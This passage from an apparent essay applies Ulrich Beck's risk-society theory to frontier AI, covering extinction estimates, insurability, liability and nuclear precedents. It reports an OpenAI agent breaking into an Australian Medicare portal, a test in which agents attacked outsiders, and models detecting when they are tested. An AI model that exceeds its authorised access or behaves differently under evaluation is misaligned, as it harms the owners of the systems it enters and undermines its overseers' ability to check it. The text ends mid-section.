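| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 8 billion |

The highest result is about 10,000 times the lowest, though nobody has disagreed about the size of the loss. The comparison is rough, because some of these people meant extinction, others included permanent disempowerment, and they had different periods in mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* still describes such estimates as useful for setting priorities, and for some decisions they are. For example, a safety measure that costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk, whatever its size, would save 8,000 lives on average using LeCun's figure, at $125,000 each, and 80 million using Yampolskiy's, at about $12 each. American regulators commonly value preventing one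 death at more than $10 million, so the measure would be well worth its cost on either estimate.

If a long halt to AI development removed the danger entirely but cost the world $10 trillion, whether it was worthwhile would depend on whose estimate we used. At $10 million a life, the halt would be worth $8 trillion by LeCun's figure, which is less than it costs, and $80,000 trillion by Yampolskiy's. The calculation works for cheap precautions, which hardly anyone opposes, but can't settle whether to take the expensive ones that people argue about.

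Agreement on the probability wouldn't settle everything either. In the arithmetic, a 0.01% chance of losing everybody equals the certain loss of 800,000 people. Most people would probably think these are very different, because after an extinction nobody is left to recover or receive compensation. The table also leaves out who chose to run the risk and who has to live with it, so no improvement in the data would answer Beck's complaint about politics.

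### Unknowable, unmeasured or unpublished

People who call AI risk unknown may mean that nobody can know it yet, that nobody has measured it, or that a company knows it but hasn't disclosed it. These cases need different remedies, but Beck's term "not-knowing" is too broad to separate them.

Nobody can yet know how an unbuilt model will behave or what people will do with it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that models' inner workings remain poorly understood. Planners often use scenarios when they do not trust a probability estimate, and the report uses four from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for the years to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement.

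Much of the ignorance about AI is more ordinary than this. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. According to Computer Weekly, data are similarly limited for the vast majority of AI risks. Because companies and governments lack good incident reporting, it is also hard to tell whether existing safety practices work. These figures could in principle be collected if somebody paid for the work and companies reported what goes wrong.

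Measurement can also fall behind AI capabilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI. They found that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evaluation gap", in which a model's pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be after release.

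Developers also know things they do not publish. Until December 2026, outsiders had to guess how much computing went into Anthropic's models. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, then disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who had published a detailed estimate for one family of Claude models, roughly halved a guess about the hardware behind it. The person who started the thread saw a larger problem, which is that many proposals for an international agreement on AI rely on watching the biggest computing centres and work less well if a dangerous model needs less computing than their designers assumed.

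Anthropic had the right figures all along. This kind of ignorance isn't manufactured uncertainty in Giddens's sense, since somebody has the answer. Nor is it manufactured doubt, because withholding evidence is different from attacking it. Companies keep such figures secret mainly because publishing them would help competitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that drawback when publishing some of OpenAI's measurements in November 2026, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the drawback.

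Pachocki disclosed pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports METR's estimate that this measure has been improving four to ten times faster at OpenAI since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But tests of what the models can do showed no matching acceleration, and researchers do not agree on why. Kaplan's figures suggest part of the reason. Three successive Claude models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, because later stages of training had improved them. So neither the amount of computing nor the pretraining loss is a reliable guide to what a model can do, let alone to how dangerous it is.

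Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing other figures, including how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the agents working inside the company. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would let them check some of the numbers, although it matters a great deal who chooses the tests.

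### White, Lidskog and Gross on ignorance

The sociologists White and Lidskog (2022) argue in *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence* that regulators should plan for ignorance instead of treating it as a gap that research will soon fill. They use "ignorance" for everything beyond the limits of knowledge, and "non-knowledge" for the part that people are aware of and can consider when making decisions.

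They describe three limits. Developers cannot learn everything about a system before they deploy it, partly because time and money are limited and partly because nobody can fully interpret a trained neural network. New knowledge also reveals what is still missing, as happened when OpenAI published its figures. And there will always be surprises that nobody thought to look for.

White and Lidskog argue that these limits apply to the people who build AI as well as to outsiders. In one of their examples, a student trained a program to tell photographs with animals from those without. It seemed to work, but it had learned to detect the blurred backgrounds that photographers use to make an animal stand out. A system like this does well on ordinary cases but may fail on unusual ones in ways that nobody predicted. Such failures are called tail risks. White and Lidskog want more research on them,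 but because research will never find them all, they also want safeguards in the places where people use AI, to limit the damage whatever its cause.

This is sensible advice, and the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 supports it. Tighter limits on internet access would have protected outsiders even though nobody had foreseen what the agents would do. But White and Lidskog wrote before ChatGPT, mostly about image recognition and similar systems, and they set aside superintelligence as speculative. Their remedy also depends on surrounding a system with safeguards, which is difficult with open-weight models that anyone can download and run. As Bengio and colleagues note, a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

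In *Risk as zombie category* (2016), Matthias Gross, whose work White and Lidskog draw on, argues that "risk" has become what Beck called a "zombie category", a concept that scholars keep using although the world it described has gone. Beck was writing about dangers that people could not estimate, and the word "risk" suggests that they can. Beck turned to non-knowledge rather late in his career. Gross thinks a theory of not knowing would have improved many of Beck's observations, including those on uninsurable dangers, and might even have replaced the idea of risk.

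Gross has a point about the largest dangers, but dropping "risk" for AI as a whole would lose something, because in Beck's use the word always implies a decision and a person who made it. "Non-knowledge" does not specify who is ignorant or whether somebody else knows. For example, the outsiders who overestimated Claude's training lacked figures that Anthropic had.

### Counting the harm

Other researchers think AI risk is becoming at least partly calculable. Frontier developers usually test whether a model has a dangerous ability and add safeguards once it passes a threshold, without estimating how much harm would follow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for making that estimate. The method divides a danger into scenarios and estimates, for each one, how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to be completed, and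 how much harm results.

Suppose hackers make 1,000 extortion attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million. With these invented numbers, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the loss rises to $400 million. Beck distrusted exactly this kind of multiplication, but every term here refers to something that people can count. They can also find out that their estimates were wrong. The paper gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when the real figures show no change, which would be a reason to review the model.

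*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to hacking. Where data were missing, human experts supplied estimates in a Delphi study, which uses repeated questionnaires to bring a panel closer to agreement. The researchers also tried language models as simulated experts, since human panels are slow and expensive. If models agree with each other much more than people do, as Kauk's results suggest, a simulated panel may make an estimate look more certain than it is.

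The paper calls risk management for frontier AI a nascent science and cites nuclear power and aviation as industries that moved from describing risk to quantifying it. Nuclear power is a good test because Beck wrote about it extensively. In 1975 an American government study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, and five had melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one for every 2,800 reactor-years. The study covered only American designs, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests the estimate was too low by a factor of about seven. That is a serious error, but much smaller than the 10,000-fold disagreement over AI catastrophe. The nuclear engineers could study pumps and valves that had failed many times before, while nobody has a comparable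 record for the parts of an AI catastrophe.

### Which hazards remain incalculable?

A harm becomes calculable when similar events keep happening, someone records them, and the record stays useful long enough to guide the next decision. Fraud and hacking keep happening and could be recorded. It is doubtful that the records would stay useful long enough while models improve every few months, but a forecast that is wrong this year can be corrected next year. Beck's claim that the consequences are "in principle incalculable" is too strong for these harms.

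Simulated tests, such as the one in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of runs, lie somewhere in between. To work out the chance of a real-world attack from that figure, someone would also have to know how often agents meet such situations and how often people stop them. Companies could record both.

Only part of the risk from biological weapons can be calculated. Researchers can test how much a model helps a novice, but serious attempts at mass murder with a pathogen are so rare that nobody can say how often they will occur. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices.

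Disagreement about values can also make a harm hard to calculate, and Beck included it in his definition of incalculability alongside missing knowledge. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness and withdrawal. Better studies could establish how large that share is and whether the apps are responsible, but they cannot settle how much it matters if someone prefers a chatbot to a neighbour.

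Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, comes closest to what Beck had in mind. There are no past cases, and the danger depends mostly on future models. Some current models can detect when they are being tested, and a bad enough mistake would leave nobody to revise the estimate. A figure of 5% or 10% for this risk is best read as a sign of how worried informed people are. It can justify taking the danger seriously, but an insurer could not use it to set a premium.

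This causes trouble for laws that sort AI by risk. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate how likely various harms are. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objects that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, where no one can work out either the probability or the impact of harm. This is right about loss of control but less convincing for most of the systems on the Act's high-risk list. For example, an auditor can count the errors made by software that sorts job applications. The Act also bans some practices, including social scoring, and a ban does not require an estimate of the probability of harm. Fry also objects that whoever draws up the risk categories has to decide whose interests count, and that people with little influence tend to be left out. This objection is harder to answer, and Beck said much the same about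 expert calculations in 1986.

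## Can frontier AI be insured?

In his 1992 article *From Industrial Society to the Risk Society*, Beck wrote that the limit of calculable risk shows up in "the refusal of private insurance". He argued that society has passed this limit when a danger looks too large or too unpredictable for insurers to cover. His main example was nuclear power.

Beck trusted insurers because they have money at stake. The owner of a chemical plant gains by calling it safe, and the engineers who built it may sincerely agree, but an insurer who wrongly believes them has to pay. Beck often pointed out that engineers could put the chance of a disaster close to zero and insurers would still refuse to cover it, because the possible loss had no limit.

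The test gives a mixed result for AI. Many American insurers have obtained the right to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Others have started to sell cover for it, but hardly any cover exists for an AI catastrophe.

### Six conditions

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, listed conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers take it on. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reduce his list to six conditions and apply them to particular AI dangers. The table shows their conclusions on hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, and on the failure of a model that many companies use.

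| Condition | Hallucination | Failure of a shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The loss happens by chance | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate how likely and how large it is | Met | Partly met |
| Customers' losses are independent of each other | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Not met |
| Customers will pay a premium that insurers can live on | Met | Not met |
| Customers don't cause the loss on purpose or grow careless once insured | Met | Met |

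Beck's "too unpredictable" corresponds to the second condition and his "too large" to the fourth. Insurers can also refuse cover for reasons that have little to do with unpredictability or size. For example, they won't cover a company that knowingly lies to investors about its AI, even if the damage is easy to calculate, because they have never covered deliberate lies.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, was stricter. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the association applied nine of Berliner's criteria to generative AI as a whole and found that it failed three outright and strained five more. One failure concerned the largest possible loss. Another was that insurers can't see which models their customers use or how carefully they use them. CSIS regards this second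 problem as the most fundamental and wants licensed outside bodies to verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed that idea, sponsored the research. But "generative AI" covers everything from a chatbot's wrong refund policy to a failure across the whole economy, so a single verdict on it means little, and it is more useful to judge each danger separately, as Leung and colleagues do.

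### The exclusions

Until recently, ordinary liability policies didn't mention AI, so insurers covered AI losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", as Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add one of three standard exclusions to their general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafted them, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's own summary of each:

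- CG 40 47, the broadest, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel and invasion of privacy) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

The words "arising out of" could apply broadly. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that if a builder used AI only for one cost estimate, and that estimate contributed to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay.

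The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in an exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and the trustees of benefit plans. The exclusion, quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The word "alleged" means that a defendant could lose its cover simply because the plaintiff's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint, as CSIS points out.

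Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state records and found 4,078 exclusion filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) equates filings with policies, but a filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, which it may then attach to many policies or none. AIG, for example, has filed for one and says it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

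Insurers have clearly secured the option to exclude AI from their policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of requests. Some people in the industry dislike the trend. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

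A blanket AI exclusion does not show that a risk is incalculable, although Beck's test, taken literally, would treat it that way. Builders' cost estimates, for example, went wrong before anyone used a chatbot to write them, and insurers know roughly what the mistakes cost. Insurers lack data on how much AI changes the error rate, and excluding AI altogether is cheaper than collecting them.

### The policies that cover AI

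Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees on a target with the system's supplier, such as a minimum accuracy, and pays if the system falls below that target. This covers model drift, in which a system gets worse because the world no longer matches the data it was trained on. The arrangement works because both sides can measure the loss and Munich Re can test the system before signing.

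Newer policies are broader. Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover for hallucinations and other model errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells up to $50 million if the customer passes an audit with quarterly tests. In December 2026 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that explicitly covers a technology firm whose AI harms a client through a hallucination, or whose AI product deteriorates over time, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026).

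Small businesses can still find it hard to buy the cover that the exclusions remove. AXA XL's AI policy, for instance, is for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, and does not cover those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market as of May 2026. They listed 55 AI threats and 26 insurance items: 14 products that cover AI, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs of threat and item from public documents, then resolved disagreements by discussion.

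| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expressly covers it | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excludes it | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The 52.7% figure is weak evidence that an insurer would pay a claim. The coders accepted marketing material, so a web page with the words "covers hallucination" counted as cover regardless of the contract's terms. Leung and colleagues call their figure an upper bound for this reason. They also counted the three standard exclusions as removing only three threats from cover, although a court could read them much more widely. More than half of the 26 items were products designed to cover AI, so a high share of cover was to be expected.

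A table from the Geneva Association gives nearly the opposite impression. It sets 14 AI risks against eight ordinary lines of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The two tables don't really conflict, because a company with little protection under its ordinary policies can still find some from specialist insurers, at least on paper.

Insurers also don't seem to focus on the most common harms. In a companion study summarized by Leung and colleagues, researchers compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which caused none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may well go unreported, since a system that slowly gets worse doesn't make the news. Still, insurers seem to prefer losses they can define clearly in a contract, which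 aren't necessarily losses they can calculate.

### Ten thousand customers and one model

A shared model's failure is hard to insure even if everyone agrees on its probability. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 through an AI error. On average it will pay 100 claims a year, or $10 million. If the errors are independent, the number of claims will almost always be between 70 and 130, so the insurer can charge each customer a little over $1,000 and keep a few million dollars in reserve.

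Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same model, and that the 1% is the chance of a fault that hits everybody at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other, so it has to keep $1 billion available all the time. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, this adds $50 million a year to the cost and raises the premium to about $6,000, at which point most customers would probably go without insurance.

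Real losses wouldn't be this perfectly linked, since companies use a model for different things and some would catch the fault. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Insurers cope with hurricanes by spreading their business over many regions, but AI risk is hard to spread this way when customers in every region and industry depend on the same few suppliers.

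Insurers have a partial precedent in the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that stopped computers around the world in July 2024. Estimates of insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums afterwards, which suggests the market can absorb a shared failure of moderate size. But that fault was obvious within minutes, whereas a model could give subtly bad medical or legal advice for months before anyone noticed.

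None of the products that Leung and colleagues examined covers losses that pile up across many insurers' customers in this way. Investors could in principle take on the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay them a high return unless a specified disaster happens, but there is no agreement yet on what that event would be for AI. Wind speed and earthquake magnitude are easy to check, but a model can be offline for a day without costing anyone much, and can do great damage while running normally.

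### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not sell them enough. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides three layers of protection for the public.

The operator of each site first buys $500 million of liability cover from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With around 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. The Act limits the industry's liability to these two layers, and Congress has undertaken to consider what further help is needed, without committing to an amount.

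The first two layers of American nuclear liability coverage might not be enough. In 2016 the Japanese government put compensation for the Fukushima accident at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, which is more than four times what those layers hold. It is hard to say whether nuclear power passes Beck's test, because private insurers cover reactors, but only up to a sum they can afford to lose.

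Trout and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI. As CSIS reports it, developers would carry roughly $500 million of risk privately, an industry fund in the low tens of billions would cover losses above that, and the government would cover losses beyond the fund. CSIS supports a layered scheme but warns that the comparison with reactors is limited. There are about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, while a fault in a model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries.

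Sharing the cost of a disaster is also difficult because there are so few frontier developers. If only five of them had to fill a $15 billion fund afterward, each would owe $3 billion. Google could pay that fairly easily, but a younger company might go bankrupt just when the money was needed. Private insurance is already limited. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, and Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

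### Insurers as regulators

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats insurance mainly as a way to prevent disasters, and secondarily as a way to compensate for them. An insurer who will have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect customers, charge careless ones more and fund safety research. For example, American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and the nuclear insurance pool inspects reactors and adds a surcharge for poorly run ones. But insurance can also make customers careless, because somebody else bears the loss. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard.

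Trout proposes that governments require the few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes. Insurers would have to cover biological weapons and the collapse of critical infrastructure, which they usually exclude. Developers couldn't meet the requirement through a "captive", an insurance company they own, because it would have little reason to question its owner.

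Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the sum insured. Beyond about $500 million, the market would probably fail. The developers would therefore have to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they couldn't agree on one, the government would make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly. Either way, one specialized insurer would study the catastrophic risks of all the leading companies.

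Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would presumably benefit from a mandate, although it did not fund the research. The proposal also has a weakness. An insurer that owes at most $2 billion loses as much in a $2 billion disaster as in a $2 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to worry more about the larger one. Trout replies that the precautions are likely to be much the same for all disasters above a certain size. This may be true of security against theft, but it is less convincing for the decision whether to train a more powerful model at all, which depends mostly on how bad the worst case could be.

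Experience with cyber insurance is discouraging too. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked customers for only shallow precautions, and routinely paid ransoms that may have encouraged more attacks. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. But they can at least charge a company more if it deploys its models more widely, which might slow the race between companies a little. A mutual owned by competing AI companies would have to be willing to charge its own members more for wider deployment.

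CSIS argues that insurers are currently "regulating by withdrawal", and that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. This overstates the effect on frontier companies, which keep building with very little cover. It may be true of a small firm whose clients ask for proof of insurance. If so, withdrawal restrains the businesses that use AI more than those that create the danger.

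### Do insurers know what they are covering?

Two scholars in Canada, Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle, made the best-known criticism of Beck's test. They studied how insurers reacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and argued in a 2004 article that Beck had misunderstood the industry. Insurers often cover things they can't calculate, relying on judgement, high prices and limits on what they will pay. They also withdraw from business they could calculate, for instance when they are short of capital.

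Trout's case studies of four kinds of insurance mostly support this. Before 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They did so because they had hardly thought about the risk, not because they had calculated it and found it small. The September 2001 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, and they rushed to exclude terrorism or raise prices. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, each dollar of cover became more than 275 times as expensive. Terrorism was no harder to predict than before the attacks, but insurers were now aware of the risk and had much less money.

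In the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers did fairly well because they had planned for epidemics. Business interruption insurers took heavy losses. Many had thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts read the policies differently.

Trout thinks cyber insurers have priced large attacks fairly well. In 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack, they paid out only 32.4% of what they took in premiums. That ratio makes their pricing look somewhat better than it was, because much of the loss fell on property policies that didn't mention hacking. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under its property cover. Silent AI cover, where policies don't mention AI, could lead to similarly unexpected claims.

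The nuclear case is the most favourable to Beck. In 1981, researchers calculated that insurers' premiums implied one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, while the government estimated one every 20,000. A 1992 study of American accident data found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But the insurers overestimated the worldwide accident rate up to 2011 by about as much as the government underestimated it.

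A premium also has to cover expenses, profit and a margin for ignorance, so the figure of 400 probably overstates how dangerous the insurers thought reactors were. But the figure shows a gap in Beck's reasoning. He was right that insurers have no reason to exaggerate safety, but they can have a reason to exaggerate danger, since it lets them charge more, at least where competitors don't undercut them.

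Trout concludes that insurers price recognized dangers well, even with little data, and fail badly with those they haven't thought of. This is close to what Beck meant by not-knowing, but it makes insurance cover a poor sign of safety, because insurers cover the dangers nobody has thought of without charging for them.

### What a refusal shows

An insurer's refusal is the strongest evidence that a risk is incalculable when the insurer would gain from covering it, and this is the kind of evidence Beck had in mind. The standard exclusions are weak evidence that AI errors are incalculable, because specialists sell cover for many of the same errors. The evidence is stronger for the failure of a model that many firms share. In a report led by AIUC, whose business is insuring AI, Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they work together on shared data,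 standards and models of catastrophe. Yet they consider losses from the failure of an upstream model provider uninsurable for now, and advise insurers to exclude them.

Even then, the refusal shows that private insurers can't cover the loss at a price people will pay. It doesn't prove that nobody can estimate the danger. In the example of the 10,000 customers, everyone knew the probability exactly and the insurance still didn't work. Governments have covered losses like that before, in nuclear power and terrorism, and could do so again without knowing the probability any better than the insurers do.

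Beck's insurance test fails completely in the worst case, human extinction. He relied on insurers' judgment because they lose money when they are wrong, but nobody would be left to make a claim after extinction. An insurer could therefore sell cover against it at any price without risking a payout.

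## Who is answerable when frontier AI does harm?

Beck thought that often nobody is liable for the damage modern hazards cause, even when everyone can see it and has a good idea where it came from. He called this organized irresponsibility and developed the idea in *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*, published in German in 1988 and in English in 1995. Frontier AI fits the idea in an unexpected way, because OpenAI has so far paid no penalty even though it admitted that one of its agents broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 and apologized.

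### The glassworks in Altenstadt

Beck's clearest example is a lead crystal factory in Altenstadt, in Bavaria. Specks of lead and arsenic fell on the town, fumes etched the windows, and residents suffered from rashes, nausea and headaches. White dust poured from the factory's chimneys, and nobody disputed the offence. Yet on the tenth day of the trial, as Beck tells it in his 1992 article, the judge offered to drop the charges in return for a fine of 10,000 marks. Three other glassworks in the area emitted the same pollutants, which counted in the defendants' favour.

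Courts usually look for one culprit and proof that it caused the harm. Pollution has many contributors, most of whom stay within their legal limits. Suppose four identical factories each emit a quarter of the dust, and a resident falls ill from breathing in one harmful speck. Each factory has only a 25% chance of being the source, so a court that asks whether a particular factory more likely than not caused the illness would clear all four. A single factory emitting the same total would lose the case. Each additional polluter therefore makes the air dirtier and the other polluters harder to hold liable.

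Judges and legislators can change such rules. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California ruled on claims by women who had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. The women couldn't tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills, so the court let them claim from the manufacturers according to market share. Since 1991, German courts have presumed that a plant caused the damage if it could have caused damage of that kind. But the presumption lapses if the operator ran the plant properly, which is the case Beck worried about most.

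Giddens separates three meanings of "responsible". A person may have caused an event, may behave in an accountable way, or may have a legal obligation. Under organized irresponsibility, people cause harm but nobody has a legal obligation for it. But Giddens adds that where people no longer agree on who owes what to whom, "culpability can appear everywhere", and someone may have to pay for harm they hardly caused. His example is a householder held responsible because a visitor slipped on the garden path.

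This makes the theory hard to test, since both a lack of lawsuits and a large number of them would seem to confirm it. A more useful question is whether the people who made the dangerous decision bear its consequences.

In a 2024 lecture at the University of York, *The organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence*, Stilgoe applied Beck's phrase to AI. One remedy would be to give each participant a separate duty. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) suggests holding developers accountable for technical flaws, user organizations for misuse, and regulators for failures of oversight. It also warns that regulators often know much less about a system than its developer does.

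### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training a model for internal use, without the safeguards of its public products. An agent running on this model was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The table also takes some dates from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on *Guardian* reporting.

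| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and notify the national cyber agency |
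| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. The company says it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister, had met Altman earlier in September and says Altman didn't mention the breach. The government then took nine days to pass the news from its inbox to the prime minister's office.

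The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings and left a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Marles called the impact "relatively minor" but the delay utterly unacceptable.

OpenAI never denied that its agent had accessed government websites, but it described the access in two ways. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI writes that its models did so "in ways they were not authorised to". A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that they had done so "in ways they were not directed to", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The change may mean nothing, but the two phrases bear on different legal requirements. Access to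 a computer must be unauthorized to be unlawful. Australia's basic hacking offence also requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorized, and if nobody directed the agent, there may be no such person.

Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. By early December the government had announced no charges. OpenAI promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). It sent Kwon to the hearing in Sydney. Altman was absent, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

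In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but kept the findings secret. One recommendation is to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a set time, which creates no duty to report yet (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Legislation is due in 2027, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

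The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it, and prosecutors don't have to prove that any executive wanted the bribe paid. A similar offence for AI agents would let prosecutors pursue a company in a case like the Medicare one without finding a person who intended the break-in.

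### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

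The American military was choosing targets with Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that searches satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports for potential targets. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The people and organizations involved describe their roles as follows.

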